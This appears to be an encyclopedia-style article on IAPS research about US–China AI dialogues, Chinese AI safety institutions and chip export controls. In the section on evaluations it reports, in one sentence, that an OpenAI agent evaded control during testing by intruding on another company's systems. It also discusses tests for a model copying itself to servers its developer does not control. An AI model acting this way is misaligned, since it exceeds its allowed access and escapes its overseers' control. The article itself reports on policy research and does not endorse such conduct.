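# IAPS research on international AI security and US–China relations, 2023 to 2025

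## What IAPS is and what it published on China

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan think tank that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and advises mainly American policymakers on them. It began publishing in September 2023, with staff in Washington, San Francisco, London and Oxford. Its work on China addresses three questions: how American and Chinese experts should talk about AI risk, which Chinese institutions work on AI safety, and how to keep restricted AI chips from reaching China. Since its first weeks, IAPS has both looked for ways to engage Chinese counterparts (the first two questions) and helped the US government deny China hardware (the third).

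### Origin and funding

IAPS began as the AI Governance and Strategy Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also works on animal welfare and global health (Rethink Priorities, 2023). In June 2023 the team had eleven staff in four workstreams, and the China workstream consisted of one person, Oliver Guest. IAPS announced its founding on 26 September 2023 and published its first report on chip smuggling eight days later.

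IAPS operates under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a tax-exempt non-profit in California, and is not a separate legal entity. Rethink Priorities runs the institute's operations, and IAPS answers to its board. Rethink Priorities' staff document *Benefits and Perks* (2025) shows that this arrangement was still in force in December 2025. Peter Wildeford co-founded both organisations.

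Most of IAPS's traceable funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported for the news site Semafor that IAPS was funded by Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for AI governance research the year before. *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024), published by the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, lists a direct grant to IAPS of $3,011,895 in January 2024. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a further $828,049 that April. The largest grant, listed in Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, was $11,510,081 over two years from April 2025. The three grants total about $15.4 million.

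IAPS does not accept money from for-profit organisations, so no chipmaker or AI developer funds its work. The rule does not prevent reliance on a single philanthropic donor. Matsakis placed IAPS in the tradition of effective altruism, a movement that has made preventing an AI catastrophe one of its priorities, and argued that lawmakers should also hear from people outside the movement. This criticism is about which problems get attention, not the accuracy of any particular report.

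A person familiar with the matter told Matsakis for the same article that IAPS was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that had also received Open Philanthropy money. Neither organisation replied to Semafor's request for comment, but four days after the article appeared, CNAS published a paper on chip smuggling with an IAPS researcher as co-author. Agreement between IAPS and CNAS on chip smuggling is therefore not independent confirmation.

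### Teams and authors

*Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes the three teams IAPS had at its launch. One worked on American AI regulation. The second worked on "compute", the processing power needed to train and run AI systems, and began by examining what existing US restrictions on chip sales were achieving. The third, "International governance & China", covered international arrangements for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), relations between China and the West, and policy inside China.

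IAPS now divides its work into Frontier Security, Compute Policy and International Strategy. Frontier Security covers AI-enabled cyber threats, research on making AI systems robust, and preparation for AI-related emergencies. Compute Policy looks for technical ways to enforce the chip rules. International Strategy studies US–China competition and the growth of government bodies for AI around the world. IAPS no longer has a separate regulation team. In 2023 it described its mission as reducing risks from advanced AI; it now describes helping policymakers "protect innovation" and refers to the intersection of AI with national security and geopolitics. The newer wording fits the mood in Washington after January 2025, but it doesn't show whether IAPS's recommendations changed too.

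Jenny Marron, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, became executive director in the second half of 2025 (IAPS, *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*). Wildeford became chief strategy officer. IAPS (2025) reports that it hired ten people that year and took in 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants.

Four authors matter most for the work on China:

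- **Oliver Guest** has been there from the start and wrote or co-wrote most of the work on dialogue and on Chinese institutions. IAPS's profile *Oliver Guest* gives the researcher's subjects as China's international engagement and technology policy. Guest is also an affiliate of the Safe AI Forum, which convenes meetings of the kind that Guest's reports recommend.
- **Karson Elmgren**, a China specialist, previously worked at RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and OpenAI, according to IST's profile *Karson Elmgren*, a page of the Institute for Security and Technology. Elmgren was writing with Guest by 2024 but seems to have joined IAPS later, since the institute's notice of their joint paper of June 2025 names only Guest as its own researcher.
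- **Erich Grunewald**, a former programmer, covers chip smuggling and the enforcement of export rules.
- **Oscar Delaney** came as a research assistant with a background in mathematics, genetics and philosophy. Delaney's early work concerned AI companies more than China, including an article with Guest, to which IAPS links, on the gaps in those companies' safety research.

In mid-2025 the database in IAPS's *Research and News* listed nine entries under Guest's name, seven under Grunewald's and two under Delaney's, so a few people had produced nearly everything IAPS had published on China by then.

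### The publications

By 2026 IAPS had filed 18 items under the tag "International governance and China", up from ten in mid-2025. That count overstates its output on China. Some items barely concern the country, such as a primer on the British, American and Japanese AI safety institutes and a paper on who should develop tests for AI models. Several are link posts, short notices linking to a paper that another institution published or led, sometimes with a single IAPS researcher among many authors. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led a paper on the future of the international AI summits, RAND published a comparison of American and Chinese AI regulation, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a study of China's counterpart to the safety institutes. The remaining items are a small group of reports on two subjects.

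One is track II dialogue. Track I refers to official talks between governments. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) uses "track II" for informal contacts between private citizens, who speak for themselves and can therefore raise matters that diplomats cannot. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises the people who organise such meetings. Guest and Williams then examined what participants can discuss without revealing sensitive information.

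The other subject is AI safety institutes (AISIs), government-backed technical bodies that study and test for risks from advanced AI. Britain and the United States founded the first two in late 2023. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* listed the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as the next to follow. China had none at that point, so in IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* the same two authors searched open sources for government-linked Chinese organisations doing similar work. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) covers the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that Chinese institutions launched in February 2025.

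The compute team's work on chips is separate from this research and assumes some knowledge of American trade law. Export controls are rules that forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad or require them to get a licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive American technology without a licence. A sale can break the rules because of the chip's capabilities and destination, or because of who is buying it. The rules also cover many goods that factories outside the United States make with American technology, which is how they apply to Nvidia's chips, made in Taiwan.

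Grunewald and Aird (2023) began this line of work with *AI chip smuggling into China*, which estimates how many chips might be smuggled in and discusses what the government could do about it. Grunewald then wrote a shorter paper with the CNAS researcher Tim Fist, published as CNAS (2023), and worked on its sequel, CNAS (2025). IAPS also lists narrower pieces, including a primer on chip production in China, a study of whether buyers could stockpile high-end consumer graphics cards to get round the controls, and an argument for a larger BIS budget. Other work covers location verification, a feature that would let a chip's owner prove roughly where the chip is, or that it is not in China. Two members of the current compute team, Cassia King and Maxwell Roberts, came to IAPS from BIS.

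| Date | Work | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | Grunewald and Aird | IAPS | Chip smuggling: routes, quantities, remedies |
| 24 October 2023 | CNAS | CNAS, with Grunewald | Chip smuggling: advice to US policymakers |
| 31 October 2023 | Guest and colleagues | IAPS | How to run international safety dialogues |
| 2 May 2024 | Guest and Williams | IAPS | Safe topics for track II dialogues |
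| Autumn 2024 | IAPS | IAPS | Chinese counterparts to the AISIs |
| 11 June 2025 | CNAS | CNAS, with Grunewald | Evidence of large-scale smuggling |
| 16 June 2025 | Singer and colleagues | Carnegie, with Guest | CnAISDA |

### The events behind the reports

The chip controls began on 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip rule applied only to chips that reached two thresholds, one for computing performance and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, soon offered Chinese customers versions of its A100 and H100 chips with slower data exchange and nearly the same computing power. BIS closed this loophole on 17 October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test as part of a wider update. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes the update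 as building on the 2022 rules with tighter restrictions. Nvidia then offered the H20, whose computing performance fell below the new limits. The first IAPS smuggling report came out thirteen days before the update, and the CNAS paper came out a week after it.

The United Kingdom hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China attended and signed the closing declaration. The guide for dialogue organisers by Guest, Aird and Heide is dated the day before the summit opened. On 15 November, according to Brookings, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official US–China dialogue on AI.

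American and Chinese officials held that dialogue once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. Beijing seems to have valued them more as a way to steady the overall relationship, much as it had used earlier climate talks.

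Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in an unofficial dialogue described by Brookings had reached the same understanding months earlier. This sequence is consistent with the case for track II diplomacy, but it does not prove that the unofficial talks led to the official statement. Four days after the Lima meeting, the international network of AI safety institutes, which had no Chinese member, opened its first conference in San Francisco.

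Events in January 2025 disrupted both lines of policy. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into tiers. Donald Trump took office on 20 January, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American systems and that anyone could download. Critics of the chip controls could now argue that the controls had failed, and supporters that they should be tightened. R1 did not help the talks either. In April, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) counted R1 among the industry advances feeding talk of an AI "arms race", and noted that the new administration had not said whether it would continue the dialogue.

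Export policy swung back and forth for the rest of the year. Investigations by the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Information* had by then found widespread evidence of smuggling, according to Epoch AI. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20. In May it abandoned the diffusion rule, and IAPS sent BIS recommendations for a successor. In July the administration said it would allow H20 sales, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. BIS formalised this in a licensing policy on 13 January 2026. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes that month's developments as sending mixed signals about US aims. The official AI dialogue stayed dormant throughout 2025, and Trump and Xi agreed to revive it only in May 2026, as Brookings reported.

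## How American and Chinese experts should talk about AI risk

Unofficial contact between American and Chinese experts on AI was much more frequent than the official talks, which lapsed after Geneva. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, cites a count of twelve track II dialogues between China and the West. IAPS wrote its two guides for such meetings, then in 2026 proposed that the governments themselves set up a standing channel for AI emergencies.

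### Advice for organisers

Guest and colleagues wrote the 2023 guide for events about catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. They kept the subject narrow because a group that tried to cover every possible harm from AI would treat each one superficially. Participants would include people from both American and Chinese institutions. Most would have technical training in AI, and none would represent their governments. Guest and colleagues chose these two countries because both lead in AI, but their poor relations make them unlikely to share safety information unprompted. They hoped that participants would agree on precautions and then press their own institutions to adopt them.

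Hardly any research existed on AI safety dialogues, so the authors drew on other sources. Their main case was the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain from 1957. Historians credit the conferences with contributing to two nuclear arms treaties. The authors also used the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They supplemented these cases with two handbooks on track II diplomacy and their own judgement, though they acknowledged that they had limited experience of safety dialogues.

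This is thin evidence. The handbooks deal mainly with violent conflicts. Only 12 of Asilomar's 139 participants came from countries that were not American allies, so it was hardly a meeting of rivals. Pugwash is a closer match, although Chinese scientists took little part in it. The guide draws on Pugwash's mistakes as well as its successes, but does not compare successful dialogues with failed ones. Its advice consists of sensible inferences that nobody had tested on AI.

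Much of that advice concerns trust. Organisers should take money only from neutral sources, because Pugwash lost credibility in the United States by relying on Cyrus Eaton, a donor Americans saw as sympathetic to communism. They should present the meeting as a joint inquiry rather than a negotiation, and include technical questions, which more often have an answer that people can work towards together. Participants should be free to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. They should also know how little influence their counterparts may have at home, so that they don't feel betrayed if a counterpart's company later does the opposite of what that person recommended.

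Guest and colleagues suggest publishing a summary afterwards. American and Chinese developers might each skip precautions because they expect the other side to do the same, and a public statement would show that experts in both countries are worried. Guest and colleagues also favour inviting people from third countries, which would make the event look less like a contest between two powers. But most countries strong in AI are American allies, so inviting more of them could look like building a coalition against Beijing. Besides China and the United States, India is the only one of the ten largest producers of AI research that is not an American ally.

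A badly run dialogue could do harm, and the authors describe three ways:

- **Excitement about powerful AI.** Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe imply that it will be very powerful, and some listeners respond by wanting to build it first. The authors had seen this reaction themselves, though they offer only anecdotes. Their remedy is to keep the discussion on safety and away from military uses.
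- **Damage to the people who attend.** Critics may accuse participants of consorting with an adversary or of conducting foreign policy without authority. Organisers can point to earlier contacts between rivals, make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves, and invite people with differing views of the other country.
- **Leaks of technical knowledge.** Participants might pass on insights about building more capable systems, which the authors call "capabilities diffusion". Organisers can forbid technical specifics, choose people who will respect the rule, and favour conceptual topics. They might even leave out researchers who work on the most advanced systems, though this would cost the meeting some of its expertise.

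The authors thought the danger of leaks was easy to overstate. A researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it, and one who thinks sharing is dangerous will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too.

Guest and colleagues offered a set of interdependent measures for discussion. A developer would need a licence from its national regulator before training a highly capable model. To get one, the developer would have to guard the model against theft and submit it to safety tests before release, ideally run by outsiders. Some tests would measure how much harm the model could do, and others how likely it was to do so. The developer could not release a model that failed. To catch unlicensed training, governments would track large clusters of AI chips and investigate any owner who had not applied for a licence. Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies would have to check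 who their customers were.

The paper offered this plan as a starting point, which participants did not have to accept. It also listed five precautions for AI companies, such as outside audits. In a survey of 51 experts, 98% of respondents had supported each one. The survey seems to have reached only Western experts, so participants in a dialogue could find out whether Chinese experts agreed.

### What participants can discuss without leaking secrets

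In their 2024 brief, *Topics for Track IIs*, Guest and Williams distinguish two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" means spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities, for example by explaining a training method. Dual-use capabilities have both civilian and military uses, so a system that writes sophisticated software can also write cyberattacks. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's offensive or dual-use systems already are. An engineer could do this by letting slip that a company's unreleased model can break into networks, even if nobody in the room learns how to copy it.

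Participants can disclose sensitive information by accident, for instance by describing which research areas a company is funding, or on purpose, in the hope that candour will build trust. A rival could then prepare countermeasures, attack a weakness it had learned about, or act more boldly because it was more certain of what it faced.

Guest and Williams found seven themes that people can discuss with little risk of either leak, provided they stay within limits.

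| Theme | Lower-risk topics | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Governance by AI developers | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and companies' safety frameworks | Revealing that a developer has started testing for a particular danger |
| National governance | Comparing regulatory systems; which risks one country can handle alone | Ranking urgent risks on the basis of unreleased systems |
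| International governance | New institutions; "red lines" that no developer should cross | Citing experiments on unreleased systems |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms for publishing research; joint bodies like those for nuclear material | Explaining how developers secure their models |
| Details of safety risks | Paths to catastrophic accidents or misuse; published research | Describing new problems seen in private systems |
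| Technical safety methods | Methods that do little to make a system more useful | Methods that also improve performance |
| Safety evaluations | Standards for auditors; tests of whether a model can evade human oversight | Tests for offensive skills, such as knowledge of bioweapons |

The technical methods show most clearly how the test works. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's preferences between its answers. This makes harmful behaviour less likely, but it also makes the model better at doing what its user wants. A rival who learned to do it well would have a more useful system for any purpose, including a military one. Anomaly detection passes the test because it flags strange behaviour, or inputs unlike anything in the training data, without making the model more capable. False alarms may even slow the system down. Human feedback is more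 an illustration of the principle than a real danger, since researchers had publicly described the basic technique years before.

For evaluations, the paper distinguishes offensive capabilities from "evasive" ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server its developer does not control. Testers often have to coax a model into showing a dangerous skill, so teaching a rival to test for bioweapons knowledge partly teaches it how to extract that knowledge. It is harder to imagine a country turning another's evasive AI into a weapon, according to the paper, although tests for evasion might help people build better autonomous agents. A later incident blurred the distinction, because an OpenAI agent reportedly evaded control during testing by intruding on the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, cites this case.

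Guest and Williams also asked whether disclosure would make the two countries race harder and neglect safety. They cite two formal models with different results. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, teams trade safety for speed, and the danger grows as they learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that sees a rival close behind has reason to give up more safety to stay ahead. In a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this happens only when "decisiveness" is high, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves a team's chance of being first. Both models assume that each developer is a single actor maximising its expected utility, which may not be true of real companies and states.

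The effect on racing also depends on what each side believed beforehand. Accurate information would calm a country that had overestimated its rival and alarm one that had underestimated it. Security agencies tend to assume the worst, which suggests that overestimates are more common, but ChatGPT took many governments by surprise. Track II meetings can correct misconceptions, but they also let participants hint at impressive secret projects that nobody can check. Guest and Williams therefore base their case for caution on national security and treat the effect on racing as unclear.

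### What changed between the two guides

The 2023 guide is about catastrophic or existential risk from misaligned AI. The 2024 brief covers catastrophic accidents and misuse, though IAPS's web summary of it uses the weaker word "severe". The intended reader also changed. Guest, Aird and Heide wrote for organisers who wanted a productive meeting, while Guest and Williams chose the two dangers they expected to worry policymakers most. The 2023 guide includes leaks of technical knowledge as one of several harms, and supposedly a modest one. In the 2024 brief, Guest and Williams chose the whole agenda based on the risk of such leaks.

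Much of the content was not new. The earlier guide had already explained how safety research can reveal ways to build stronger systems, and had recommended conceptual topics for that reason. Both publications took the same five precautions for AI companies from the same survey. The main addition is unintended capabilities disclosure, which the earlier guide did not discuss. The 2024 list omits licensing of training runs and tracking of chip clusters, which were the core of the 2023 plan.

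The brief does not cover whether attending a dialogue exposes people to espionage, or whether American export controls on China belong on the agenda. Guest and Williams also do not say how much safety benefit is worth giving up to prevent a leak. That omission limits the list's usefulness, because the test may exclude the most valuable conversation.

Guest and Williams mention in a footnote that some American policymakers object to dialogues because Washington has to make concessions to get them, and they accept that they may not persuade such readers. The objection is stronger against official talks, since private citizens cannot offer concessions on tariffs or chip licences. Former officials answered in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. But Guest and Williams want participants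 to withhold exactly this information, and Beijing could make the same argument about America.

### Where the two countries' interests overlap

A topic that is safe to discuss may still be unproductive if the two sides see it differently. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They coded passages by the risk or form of governance discussed, then graded how closely the two sides agreed. They found strong agreement on making AI reliable and transparent to users, on using AI to improve safety, and on consulting a range of stakeholders. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, evaluations and outside audits, and weak on risk assessments and on controls over inputs such as computing power.

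These results support IAPS's choice of evaluations and audits as topics, but they also show that American and Chinese experts can use the same words with different aims. American documents present outside audits as independent scrutiny, while Chinese documents present them more as an option for companies that cannot do the work themselves. Chinese evaluations concentrate on politically sensitive content. One Chinese benchmark classifies hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while American evaluations test whether a model makes a weapon easier to build. IAPS recommended pre-deployment risk assessment in both guides, but the American and Chinese documents agree only weakly in that area.

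Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump later rescinded. Their study is also not fully independent of IAPS's work, because Guest and Elmgren commented on drafts and Siddiqui had contributed ideas to the 2024 brief.

Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of negotiating with China and six people from track II or AI safety work to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue, on how feasible progress was and how much it would matter. Both groups considered cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The track II group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The thirteen participants came from one researcher's contacts and referrals, so the results can't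 show which group is right, but the gap suggests that people who run unofficial dialogues may expect too much from official ones.

Across both groups, the topics that scored best on combined feasibility and value were chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear weapons. Guest and Williams had also recommended talking about how to keep dangerous AI from others. But they would least want experts to compare testing methods when the subject is biological threats, so the subject on which the two governments' interests align best is among the hardest to discuss in technical detail.

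IAPS staff also wrote about talks among larger groups of countries. Guest and Williams had suggested that track IIs might lead to an "IPCC for AI", named after the UN's climate science panel. Later in 2024 Guest and Renan Araujo co-wrote a paper, led by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and the Centre for the Governance of AI, on international scientific assessments of AI's risks. It favoured both a broad assessment run through the United Nations and a separate, narrower one on advanced AI led by independent scientists. Guest also co-wrote the Oxford Martin paper on the global AI summits, which have since moved away from the risks that concerned IAPS in 2023. IAPS's notes on the fourth summit, in India, describe a focus on practical uses of AI and inclusive growth.

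### From unofficial talks to a crisis channel

After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to revive official talks, IAPS turned to what governments would do in an emergency. Guest had left for the British AISI, and Karson Elmgren had taken over the international strategy team. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh proposed a way for each government to warn the other of urgent events, such as an AI system that malfunctions dangerously or a compromised one that attacks infrastructure in several countries. No such channel existed at the time. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and no one on the call is required to understand AI.

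Existing hotlines have also failed for political reasons. Beijing did not answer calls after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh therefore wanted a voluntary channel limited to technical facts, which officials would use routinely so that it was working when they needed it. They preferred civilian agencies to military ones because Beijing tends to cut military contacts first. They also argued that if both governments fear the same incidents, neither gains by demanding concessions in exchange for the channel. This argument depends on the fears being roughly equal, and Elmgren and Koh had only early signs of that.

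In September, Godek and Elmgren published the full proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They recommend a standing body with four tasks: agreeing on definitions of AI risks and incidents, sharing information routinely, setting procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and reviewing incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the two governments would build up the body in phases. Existing military channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

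Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met for more than 25 years to reduce dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. They conclude from it that the two countries can sustain talks that are regular, narrow and useful to both. The agreement has lasted, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025) records a meeting in November of that year. But the talks have also broken down when relations were worst. Beijing suspended them in 2022, the year of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* dates the last session before the break to December 2021. The agreement is therefore an encouraging precedent for routine exchanges, but much less so for talks during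 a crisis.

The two governments have since agreed to create an incident channel, though by late November 2026 there was no public sign that it was working. Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that they were due to hold the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted solely to AI in mid-September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. China's commerce ministry later confirmed a first AI dialogue and said it was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

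On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI", so the two sides had not yet agreed on a name for the technology or a definition of an incident. IAPS had argued for such a channel for months, but there is no public evidence that its work influenced the agreement.

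The arrangement also differs from IAPS's design. Elmgren and Koh suggested that the State Department lead for the United States, with technical support from the government's AI testing centre. R Street, a free-market think tank that favours talks without commitments, argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI safety. Placing the dialogue within trade talks also makes it easier for either side to use it as a bargaining chip, which critics of concessions fear.

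In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

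## Which Chinese institutions work on AI safety

In 2024 IAPS drew up a list of Chinese institutions that could be contacted to exchange information on testing AI models. Several of them later formed the core of CnAISDA.

### What an AI safety institute does

IAPS based its criteria on *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), which describes the British, American and Japanese institutes. None has regulatory powers. Their core functions are research, standards and cooperation, which in practice means studying how to test models, writing guidelines for industry, and bringing governments, companies and scientists together. Most of this work supports safety evaluations of advanced models.

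The standard for comparison comes from three allied democracies where the institute that tests models is not the regulator. In China, the main AI regulator requires companies to test their models and then reviews the results. A search for bodies that resemble an AI safety institute can therefore undervalue this regulator, the Chinese body with the most power.

IAPS also considered whether China should join the international network of AISIs. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed three tiers of membership. Core members would vote and see all shared material, associates would join working groups, and observers would contribute expertise to particular projects. America and its allies might not want the Chinese government in the network, so the paper suggested admitting selected Chinese scientists, university centres and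 research organisations to the lower tiers.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, and China was not among them. But some Chinese experts attended parts of the first meeting, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Something like the observer role therefore already existed informally.

### The search for Chinese counterparts

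Elmgren and Guest (2024) used three search methods in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. They reviewed English-language work on Chinese AI governance, including publications by Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. They searched Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou in Mandarin for "AI Safety Institute", and for "AI safety" combined with words for testing, standards and diplomacy. Then they ran similar searches on Chinese government websites.

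To be listed, an institution had to perform at least one of the three core functions and be part of the government or closely linked to it. An institution whose main work was something else had to show more than one sign of activity in a core function. The government requirement ruled out most university groups and companies, so the list covers institutions that might talk to a foreign AISI rather than those that do the most safety research in China. Elmgren and Guest recommended five institutions.

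| Institution | What it is | Best suited to | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) | Think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Evaluations | Tested over 60 models from more than 30 organisations by March 2024 |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed research lab | Research, evaluations and cooperation | SALAD-Bench, which covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons |
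| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Standards | A voluntary framework for managing AI risks, including loss of human control |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | Cooperation | A yearly international forum; track II meetings |
| BAAI (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) | Government-backed lab that builds large models | Cooperation | Co-hosted a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists on extreme risks |

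The evidence for some of these choices is mixed. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies submit models to CAICT largely for commercial reasons, because a good score impresses customers. Shanghai AI Lab wanted to do more abroad but had done little. TC260's February 2024 guidance on testing generative AI encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but set no tests for them. The committee then began turning the guidance into a more authoritative national standard, and the first draft left out the passage on long-term risks.

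Elmgren and Guest judged two other important institutions to be poor partners. One was Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, whose director, Gao Wen, co-wrote one of the most detailed Mandarin papers on how AI might escape human control. Gao had addressed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, on AI in 2018. But the lab is one of China's main "cyber ranges", where people practise cyberattack and defence in simulations, and it has a formal partnership with a military university. If a foreign AISI worked with the lab to test models for hacking skills, it might end up helping the Chinese military.

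The other was the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet censor and its leading AI regulator. Companies must test their generative models and submit them to this agency before offering them to the public. Elmgren and Guest warned that technical cooperation with the agency could contribute directly to human rights abuses. They also thought that if China ever blocked a model because it could copy itself or help build a bioweapon, the agency would probably make that decision. The five recommended partners could only advise on it.

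### One word for safety and security

The Mandarin word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". When the Communist Party has called for AI that is *ānquán* and controllable, it has usually meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. An institution with "AI safety" in its name may therefore work on censorship, cybersecurity, catastrophic risk or all three, so Elmgren and Guest had to check what each one tested.

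BAAI's evaluation platform, FlagEval, has a "safety and values" section that checks whether a model damages China's national image or slanders the Communist Party. It also checks whether a model produces material useful for cyberattacks or reveals private information, both of which a British or American tester would recognise as safety issues. In 2024 FlagEval had no tests for whether a model could manipulate people or copy itself to an outside server, although the British AISI was already developing such tests.

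CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark is similarly mixed. It contains 400,000 questions in Chinese, some on politically sensitive content and others on "AI consciousness", a category that includes "anti-human inclinations" and "appeals for rights". Elmgren and Guest could not tell whether CAICT saw such answers as signs of a dangerous model or only as potentially misleading to users. They also considered whether "rights" was a typo for "power", since the two words sound the same in Mandarin and Western researchers often worry about AI that seeks power, but they decided that "rights" was more likely.

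In the benchmark's first round in early 2024, CAICT asked eight models 7,343 questions and published the scores without saying which model received which. The "safety score" counted refusals as successes, so a model that refused every question would have scored perfectly. A foreign tester can't determine from a single score of this kind whether a model withholds weapons advice or merely avoids politics.

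In *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap*, published by RAND in December 2024, Guest and Wei identify three differences in how the United States and China govern general-purpose AI: the focus of domestic regulation, its key principles, and the approach to international governance.

The Carnegie paper on CnAISDA by Singer and colleagues reports that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require evaluations aimed mainly at politically sensitive content. The draft rules were more restrictive, but the final version gives equal weight to development and *ānquán*. The paper also notes that Beijing has traditionally preferred to work through the United Nations internationally. The American AISI, by contrast, tested for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, could not regulate, and chaired the network of AISIs outside the UN system.

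### How China got its own institute

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. Little official information about CnAISDA existed, so part of their account relies on interviews that outsiders cannot check.

A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. The Bletchley summit and the first two AI safety institutes (AISIs) gave them a model to copy. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese AISI. The next month, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, which set out economic and social plans for five years, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the Chinese AISI, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it.

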